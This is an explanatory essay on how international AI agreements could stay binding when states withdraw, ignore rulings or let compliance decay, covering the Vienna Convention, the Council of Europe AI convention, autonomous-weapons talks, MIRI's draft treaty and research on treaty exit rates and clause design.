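# Keeping international AI agreements binding when states withdraw or ignore rulings

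## How treaties bind states, and which AI agreements are on the table

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments use treaties to cap arsenals, lower tariffs, protect human rights and cut pollution. In the past few years, officials, researchers and campaigners have also proposed treaties on artificial intelligence, with aims ranging from shared testing of the most capable models to a ban on training models above a certain size. Getting states to sign is hard, and much of the debate is only about that. But states also leave treaties they have signed, ignore rulings against them, or stay in but do less and less of what they promised. An AI agreement would face the same problems.

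### How a state takes on a treaty

States usually consent to a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. For most important treaties, signing only signals an intention to join, and a signatory has little obligation beyond avoiding acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, after whatever approval its own constitution requires. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and each of them becomes a party, meaning a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force. News reports tend to count signatures, but ratifications are the better guide to which states have obligations to each other.

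The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for how treaties bind states. Article 26 states the basic principle that parties must perform their treaties in good faith, and under Article 27 a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. China and Russia are parties to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. It does accept many of the rules as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty.

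No global police force enforces these rules. An international court can decide a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto either. Enforcement by a higher authority is therefore almost unavailable against the states that matter most to AI. When treaties hold, it is because other parties can respond to a breach by suspending their own obligations, because a reputation for breaking promises makes later agreements harder to get, and because domestic courts and officials get used to applying the rules. Governments also tend to sign what they already meant to do, so compliance rates overstate how much treaties change their behaviour.

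### The rules on leaving

Withdrawal is a state's lawful exit from a treaty by its own decision; older treaties call it denunciation. *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Helfer, explains that states may write whatever exit terms they like, and that a state that ratifies a treaty accepts those terms along with the rest. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. A state that announces its withdrawal without meeting these conditions remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations. A treaty with many parties normally continues among the rest when one leaves, but a treaty between two states ends. A state cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty unless the text or the other parties allow it.

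Some treaties contain no exit clause. Article 56 then presumes that no party may withdraw, with two exceptions: where the parties evidently meant to allow it, or where the nature of the treaty implies a right to go. A state relying on either exception must give twelve months' notice. (The notice period is the time between announcing withdrawal and being released.)

The phrase about a treaty's "nature" conceals a disagreement among the drafters that would affect AI agreements. Helfer says that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared drafts for the UN's International Law Commission, tried to sort treaties into types. In his scheme, states could leave agreements on technical or scientific cooperation and the founding charters of international organisations, but not disarmament treaties. An AI agreement might well cap dangerous training, pool safety research and set up an agency, and so fit all three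 types. Each side in a dispute over withdrawal would then have a respectable argument.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee answered that the drafters had left the clause out on purpose and that the rights belonged to the country's people, whatever their government later decided. The UN Secretary-General also refused the denunciation, saying it would require every other party's consent. North Korea later resumed reporting to the Committee. The case is a limited precedent, however, because it involved a weak state and a treaty whose other members lost nothing by waiting. Helfer also notes that lawyers still disagree about whether Article 56 is customary law. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, so an AI treaty that relied on the lack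 of an exit clause to keep it in would depend on that unsettled question, and negotiators should state the withdrawal terms explicitly instead.

Article 60 deals with a state that wants to stop performing because somebody else has cheated. The cheating must amount to a material breach: a repudiation of the treaty that the Vienna rules do not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured one may then terminate the treaty or suspend it. Suspension is a halt in performing a treaty, or in a member's rights under it, while membership continues. With more parties the options are narrower:

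- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach radically changes everyone's position.

Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example for that last rule, and a cap on AI training would qualify for the same reason. If one state secretly trains a far more capable system, the others have limited their own training without getting the restraint they were promised in return. But the state alleging the breach is the first to judge whether one occurred. Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties and normally to wait three months for objections, but if the accused state denies the breach, the Vienna rules mostly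 just require the two states to seek a peaceful settlement.

A government may instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change is fundamental, was unforeseen by the parties, and radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this argument to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The court found that the end of communism, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge were not enough. An AI treaty will probably open with a preamble about how fast the technology is advancing, which would make the argument even harder to win because no party could later call the progress unforeseen.

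Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but it keeps the rights and duties that arose while it was a member. If a party runs a forbidden training job in March and its withdrawal takes effect in June, the other parties keep their legal claim over the March training. However, the trained model still exists, as does everything the engineers learned by building it, and Article 70 provides no remedy for that. Negotiators who want to address this need a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force for a set time after a state leaves.

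### Three ways an agreement fails

A treaty can fail visibly and lawfully when a state withdraws. The United States, for example, gave notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left six months later.

An ignored ruling is a decision by a court, tribunal or treaty body that the losing state does not carry out. In July 2016, for example, an arbitral tribunal found largely for the Philippines in the South China Sea case. China declared the award null and void and has not complied with it.

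Compliance decay is a gradual decline in how fully parties carry out a treaty while they remain members. World Trade Organization members must regularly report their subsidies. Roughly a quarter failed to do so in 1995, and roughly half failed two decades later.

The Vienna Convention regulates withdrawal in detail but leaves rulings to whatever court or panel the parties have set up. It offers almost no remedy when compliance gradually decays, because reporting late or cooperating grudgingly with an inspection will rarely amount to a material breach. An AI agreement therefore has to cover rulings and decaying compliance in its own text.

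### The one AI treaty that states can already join

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of Europe (2026) recorded that ratification on 15 May, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from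 members. The convention takes effect after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification, so even if four governments ratified in mid-December 2026, it would not bind anyone until April 2027.

The United States signed on the opening day and has not ratified. China has not signed.

The convention lacks the strict obligations that an AI safety agreement would need on national security, defence and private companies. Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law, and excludes national defence entirely. Public authorities must follow the convention's principles, but for private companies each party chooses between applying the principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's treaty database lists the choices made so far: Norway will apply the principles to private actors,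 the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures.

Oversight under the Council of Europe's AI convention is mostly domestic. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate its own independent oversight mechanism, and Article 24 requires reports to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all members. States outside the Council of Europe that join must help fund the monitoring mechanism, under Council of Europe rules. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose (Article 29), so no court can rule on a dispute unless they choose one. Under Article 35, a party may withdraw at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. This notice period is about a quarter of the Vienna Convention's default. Few governments will bother to leave, though, because membership is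 such a light burden. They are more likely to stay and let compliance decline, by filing thin reports and leaving their oversight bodies without staff.

### Autonomous weapons: a mandate without a treaty

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The CCW is a framework convention, which sets general rules and leaves particular matters to protocols that states attach to it. Its five protocols cover blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among other things. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a sixth. Under their plan, states would negotiate for twenty-five days in Geneva in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI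 weapons treaty talks*).

The CCW's review conference discussed autonomous weapons from 16 November and closed on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Support for a treaty was broad. At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Løvold had earlier cited a tally of 130 countries worldwide. But the CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 parties a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate"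 had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Judging by the text, the Red Cross has the better case, because either the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as it did in 2026.

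If a protocol does emerge, Article 9 of the CCW already largely sets its exit terms. A party can denounce the convention or any of its protocols on one year's notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the year runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. An AI safety agreement could similarly keep a withdrawing state bound until a crisis or an open investigation ends.

### Statements and proposals

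At the end of 2026, all other international AI agreements are either proposals or political declarations, which are not legally binding.

On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by the leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted twenty-one countries. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also say UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. In treaty practice, verification means the ways parties check that others keep their commitments.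 The leaders call only for exploring such an institution, though some press coverage described the statement as a demand for binding international oversight. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote.

France hosted a further declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories pledge to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Including companies is new, and sensible because companies build the models. The declaration also shows the limits of this form of agreement, since neither the United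 States nor China signed and a company that loses interest can stop taking part.

Singapore's proposal is closer to treaty law. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The convention would presumably work like the one on climate change, with principles and institutions first and specific duties later. Balakrishnan also wanted a body to set technical standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Singapore has published no draft articles. If its diplomats copied the climate convention's exit clause, a party could not give notice of withdrawal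 during its first three years and would remain bound for a year after giving notice.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One advantage of the G20 is that it includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the September statement. But the G20 issues communiqués, which have no parties, notice period or tribunal, so a later government could drop the compact without telling anyone.

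The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risks, has proposed a fuller scheme called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its proposers accept that it would need both the United States and China to be effective. The pause order would be the hardest part to enforce. A government told to stop its leading company mid-training would be in the position of a state that has lost a case in court, with far more money at stake than in most judgments.

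### The running example: the MIRI draft

The most complete text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI thinks superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, is likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full agreement with commentary, including terms for withdrawal and breach. No government has taken it up, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. It is the running example here because it has specific articles and numbers to test.

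Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all states. An Executive Council would govern it, with those two as the initial members, and other powerful states could be added later. They keep the Council small so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

The central restriction is on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

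| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would immediately stop developers from training new models at the scale of some existing ones, though people could keep using those. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation each year, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and would let the coalition change the thresholds.

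Member states would verify compliance by monitoring AI chips. They would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later do some of their work. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against states that don't join, and would disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary.

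Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower will find that the treaty sacrifices too much, and a future government in either country may agree. It is therefore worth examining how the draft would hold up after the people who signed it have left office.

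### What is different about AI

The obvious difference is speed. Breakout time is how long a state would need, after it stops complying, to obtain what the treaty forbids. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for about a year. For the MIRI draft a rough calculation gives a very different figure. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might use 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 29,000 chip-days:

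- Sixteen chips, the most anyone may keep unmonitored, would need about five years to reach the ban, though only eighteen days to reach the monitoring threshold.
- A monitored site with 100,000 such chips, if its government expelled the inspectors, could reach the ban in about seven hours.
- The same site running for the twelve months of a Vienna-style notice period could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than a thousand times the limit.

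These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because real projects need preparation and lose time to faults, while lower-precision arithmetic would shorten all these times. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion. The sixteen-chip rule works against hidden clusters, but a notice period designed for missile or tariff treaties gives the other parties almost no protection against a state that already has the hardware and uses it before its withdrawal takes effect.

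Because few states lead in AI, an AI agreement would lose much of its purpose if either the United States or China left. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has around 190 parties and survived North Korea's announced departure in 2003. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too high. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. With a gap that small, each side can fear losing the lead after a few months of honest compliance.

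An AI treaty would bind states, but private companies build most of the systems it would cover. Each state would therefore have to turn its promises into domestic law, license or inspect its own firms, and answer to the other parties when a firm cheats. Arms control offers some precedent, since the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into commercial plants. But the convention did not require the chemical industry to give up its most valuable product line, as an AI treaty might require of AI companies. Compliance could start to fail inside a company or an underfunded regulator, well before any minister decided to break the agreement.

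The supply of chips favours a treaty more than anything else does. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore cut off a state that leaves the treaty, which gives them more leverage than climate negotiators ever had. But this leverage works slowly, because chips last for years and the seven-hour run uses chips that the departing state already owns. It also weakens as China builds up its own chip industry.

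## How often states leave, why, and what it costs them

Before drafting an exit clause for an AI agreement, negotiators need to know roughly how often states leave treaties, why they leave and what they lose. Researchers have counted the departures fairly well, but it is much harder to show that a particular clause kept a state in.

### The base rates

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. The number of withdrawals grew over the period, but so did the number of states and treaties. In eight of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals came to 1 percent or less of all ratifications up to that point. Withdrawals were also concentrated in a few treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945,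 only 191 (3.5 percent) had lost a member. Among treaties from the first five years after the war, 14 percent had, and Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life.

Many withdrawals are uncontroversial because the treaty was obsolete or the parties agreed to end it together. Of 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010, Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, classes 572 as unilateral exits, the contentious kind in which one state leaves while the others stay bound. That is equivalent to 0.8 percent of the 74,255 ratifications.

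*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the best data on how often states leave international organisations. Its dataset, compiled from news archives, covers exits by 198 states from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. It includes only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Of the 488 exits, about a fifth were suspensions imposed by the other members, and 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate of withdrawal has not risen in recent decades.

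If the United States and China each left an AI agreement at Helfer's typical rate, about 0.2 percent a year, the chance of losing at least one of them within ten years would be about 4 percent. The real risk is almost certainly higher, because Helfer and Schmidt count only multilateral treaties, and Helfer notes that withdrawals from two-party treaties are much more common. The closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China are the two-party treaties between Washington and Moscow. The United States left two of the most important, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Schmidt's data include multilateral security treaties, but only nine cases in which a state was the first to leave one, which is too few to say much about arms control.

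### Most threats come to nothing, and half of leavers return

States threaten to leave far more often than they actually leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report one calculation that about 90 percent of threats are never carried out. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It won lower costs, particularly in comparison with China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Such a threat is usually a bargaining move by a government that has failed to get its way inside the organisation, so members who receive a notice of withdrawal often still have room to negotiate.

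About half of the states that leave come back. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The Netherlands was outside the International Whaling Commission from 1959 to 1962, and Iceland from 1992 to 2002.

This is less reassuring for an AI agreement. UNESCO can wait five years for a member to return and lose mainly money and influence. A state that withdrew from an agreement capping AI training could exceed the cap long before it rejoined, and rejoining would not undo the training.

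### The American mass withdrawal of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 in the UN system and 35 outside it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). At a worldwide rate of three to four withdrawals a year, that many would take about nineteen years.

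The comparison is exaggerated because most of the 66 are not organisations in the sense that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so a state cannot withdraw from them. Under the definition used in the historical data, the memorandum contains as many withdrawals as occur worldwide in a year or two. Some of these may never take effect, because most institutions impose a waiting period, during which governments can change their minds.

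Still, the list matters for AI because it includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, as McBrien (2026) reports in *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*. Singapore's foreign minister has asked states to explore a framework convention for AI. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) calls the memorandum's practical impact hard to measure, partly because the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies.

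The administration stayed in the institutions where the United States has the most formal power. It kept the US veto on the UN Security Council and the largest voting share at the World Bank. This mildly supports the MIRI draft's proposal to give the United States and China the initial seats on a small Executive Council.

In this episode, the United States left at least four of about 90 formal organisations. That is more than 4 percent in one year, over twenty times Helfer's typical rate. If an American government left at that pace every year for a decade, the chance of its abandoning any given agreement would be more than one in three. This is a pessimistic alternative to the earlier 4 percent figure, because no past decade has had exits at that rate. But the historical data stop in 2022, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves, in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), allow that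 future exits may not follow the old pattern. Negotiators would be wise to plan for a risk well above 4 percent.

### Which causes hold up

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to withdraw from international organisations when their preferences differ from those of the other members. They find no systematic link between withdrawal and the popular explanations of nationalism and populism, since many nationalist governments stay in their organisations. Falling power also predicts withdrawal. A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to force a renegotiation now, while a rising state can wait. This suggests that a party to an AI agreement would be more likely to withdraw if it thought it was losing its lead.

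Most states that leave do so alone, over a single grievance. But when a powerful state leaves, others become more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. Exits also cluster during geopolitical upheaval, as in the late 1930s and the years around 1950, when the Soviet Union and its allies walked out of several global bodies. Governments would probably be negotiating an AI agreement during similar upheaval.

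Researchers disagree about whether strong institutions drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they tested this in several ways and found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, used the same exit data for 1945 to 2014 but found more withdrawals where members can outvote each other or have handed tasks to an independent secretariat. The effect was stronger for democracies. Their explanation is that elected governments suffer politically at home for decisions they could not block.

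The disagreement matters for AI because an agency that can inspect data centres and order a pause would have more authority than almost any existing organisation. The data for those years contain only 188 withdrawals across 493 organisations, so few that the result may depend on how researchers measure authority. The question is still open, so drafters cannot safely assume that giving an agency strong powers won't lead states to leave.

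### What leaving costs

Schmidt has the most careful estimate of what a state loses by leaving. Schmidt uses 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty unilaterally, and tests whether other states then became less willing to join treaties with it. Each case compares the leaver's former treaty partners with states that had never belonged to the treaty, matched on factors including trade, power, form of government and past cooperation with the leaver. The outcome is the number of treaties a state ratifies each year that the leaver has already joined. The estimate uses a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among former partners after the exit and subtracts the change among the outsiders over the same years.

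Former partners ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties over the seven years after an exit. For a typical treaty with 25 members, Schmidt calculates 339 ratifications instead of an expected 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The usual idea of reputation does not easily explain this, because withdrawal is public and any state could conclude that the leaver is unreliable. Schmidt attributes the decline to damaged relations between the leaver and the remaining members. Cooperation did not generally fall before the exit, which counts against the view that withdrawal is merely a symptom of relations that had already worsened. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields.

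France's experience after 1966 shows how withdrawing from one agreement can damage a state's wider treaty relations, though it is not a typical case. President de Gaulle took France out of the agreement governing NATO forces stationed on its territory and told the United States to remove its troops. President Johnson ordered officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pressed for concessions to punish France. NATO members began joining fewer multilateral agreements with France than comparable states outside NATO did. Friendly states outside NATO kept quiet, and the Soviet ambassador said Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty. French treaty relations had recovered by 1972, but in the wider data the damage lasts longer and depends little on whether the withdrawing state changes leaders.

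Political-risk firms are also more likely to downgrade states that leave, and these states win fewer of the elected seats on the UN Security Council, according to *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). Losing elected seats is not a threat to the United States or China, which have permanent ones. The other penalties look small compared with the possible gains from AI. Twenty-nine missing ratifications over seven years would hardly deter a government that expected one training run to give it a decisive lead. Concern for reputation may help keep middle powers in an AI agreement, but the agreement itself needs to impose most of the penalties for leaving if it is to hold the two leading states.

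### What high compliance proves

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations probably observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time" (quoted in Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). Most specialists accept something like this claim but disagree about what it means.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took states' general compliance as a sign that treaties work. They argued that states usually comply because they negotiate texts that suit their interests, their officials build routines around those texts, and reassessing the benefits of every obligation would take a lot of work. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, governments' lack of money, staff or control, or the time needed to make changes, rather than to deliberate cheating. They recommended clearer rules, better information, help for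 states that fall behind and talks to settle disagreements, and considered coercive sanctions too costly for routine use.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that high compliance is mostly not good news about cooperation. They measured a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply with a shallow treaty while barely changing their behavior, so a high compliance rate may mean only that they promised very little. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so deterring it takes harsher punishment.

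A high compliance rate does not show that a treaty changed what states do. Suppose forty states join a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and thirty-six of them have no company that could attempt one. Of the other four, two comply and two cheat. Compliance is 95 percent across all forty states, but 50 percent among the four that could have broken the ban. The treaty has changed the behaviour of at most two states, and of none if those two had no plans for such a run anyway.

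One could test the two camps' claims by checking whether states kept deep treaties that had weak enforcement. But a treaty's depth can only be estimated, because nobody observes what states would have done without it. For AI, the answer probably depends on the obligation. A ministry that cannot find all its country's chips needs help, and a dispute over whether several linked training runs count as one needs a clearer definition. But a government that approves a forbidden training run at a monitored data centre has chosen to break the treaty, so Downs and his colleagues have the better argument about the central ban.

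### Why clauses get too little credit, or too much

The same problem affects research on exit clauses. Negotiators insist on strict clauses where they expect trouble, so these clauses may appear in the treaties most likely to lose members. But states that never intend to leave may also readily accept strict terms, and researchers may then wrongly attribute their continued membership to the clause.

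In a hypothetical set of 200 treaties, half are calm and half are troubled. Without a long notice period, one in ten calm treaties and four in ten troubled ones would lose a member over a given time. A long notice period halves both risks, and negotiators add such a clause to 80 of the troubled treaties but only 20 of the calm ones.

| | Without long notice | With long notice |
|---|---|---|
| Calm treaties | 8 of 80 lose a member | 1 of 20 |
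| Troubled treaties | 8 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All treaties | 16 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

Long notice halves the risk in every treaty that has it, but the bottom row alone makes it look useless or even slightly harmful. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure how troubled each treaty was at the start. Usually they have only rough substitutes, such as the treaty's subject or how its members vote at the UN.

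### Whether exit clauses bring states in

Exit clauses may also affect who joins a treaty and how much members invest in it. Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to ratify, and perhaps to accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if the deal turns out badly. But in theory it also makes members less willing to invest in a treaty that their partners may abandon.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tests whether exit terms affect signing, using 619 environmental treaties. Its statistical model accounts for states' tendency to join treaties that are already popular or that their neighbours have joined. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for treaties that required more than a year's notice of withdrawal than for those that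 required exactly a year. But only about 2 percent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required such long notice, and in the data for 1994 to 2004 the effect was in the opposite direction. The ten-fold figure probably reflects something else about those few treaties, so it is not good evidence that strict exit terms will attract members.

Peacock and colleagues also found that the odds of a state signing a treaty were roughly half as high when the treaty stated no notice period as when it required one year's notice, which is a reason to write the exit terms down. A state that had signed four treaties with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another like them as a state that had signed only one. Officials may trust familiar wording, or may not want to explain a change to their ministers. Either way, drafters of an AI agreement that asks for unusual restraint on training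 could avoid some argument by using familiar wording wherever it is adequate.

International organisations are also more likely to have an exit clause if they can decide without unanimity. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, examined 264 organisations founded since the Second World War. Exit clauses appeared in 39 of the 94 that decide unanimously, 70 of the 122 that decide by majority, and 37 of the 48 that give some members more votes than others. After allowing for subject matter, differences in power and other factors, they put the chance of an exit clause at almost 70 percent without unanimity and 40 percent with it. They argue that weak states without a veto want to be able to leave because they can't block changes they dislike. They don't claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both at once, and they didn't test whether the clause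 brought in more members.

Daßler and colleagues also argue that an exit clause can work for decades without anybody invoking it, if a credible threat to leave is enough to restrain the powerful members. They note that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had earlier found that organisations with exit clauses did not generally lose members more often than those without.

India and Brazil would have no seat or veto on the MIRI draft's initial two-member Executive Council. By this reasoning they would ask for a right to leave, which the United States and China would find easier to grant than a veto. Losing India or Brazil would also do much less damage than losing the United States or China, so the draft could reasonably set easier exit terms for states without frontier developers.

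### Grading the evidence

Claims about treaty provisions rest on evidence of very different quality, and three grades are enough to sort most of them:

- Statistical association is a pattern across many treaties that survives some allowance for other differences. Schmidt's estimate is a good example, because it follows the same states before and after an exit and has a comparison group. The ten-fold effect of long notice is a poor one.
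- Close case comparison sets side by side two cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the provision, or follows one case through a change in the rules. It can show how a provision worked, and for provisions that only a few treaties contain it is often the best evidence anyone will get.
- Plausible argument reasons from incentives without a direct test. The claim that a deep AI treaty needs punishment to hold is of this kind, as is the advice to offer weaker states an exit in place of a veto.

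This ranking of evidence is not rigid, and a careful comparison of two treaties can be better evidence than a regression that depends on a dozen treaties. A provision also doesn't need the highest grade of evidence to be included in the agreement. A plausible argument is enough for one with little downside, such as familiar wording, but a provision that might make the United States or China refuse to sign should have stronger support.

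## Writing the withdrawal clause

Withdrawal terms seldom decide whether a government leaves a treaty. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, studied these terms in more than 2,500 investment treaties. They think the terms matter mainly because they determine when a withdrawal takes effect, and because leaving unlawfully has consequences. The government's own public may object, other states may trust it less, and it remains legally bound by the treaty. Timing matters more for AI than for investment, since a few months outside the treaty could be enough to train a forbidden model.

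### Whether to have a clause at all

The standard figures on exit clauses come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010), which used a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series. Helfer reports that 60 percent of them had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, and Helfer suggests in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many parties.

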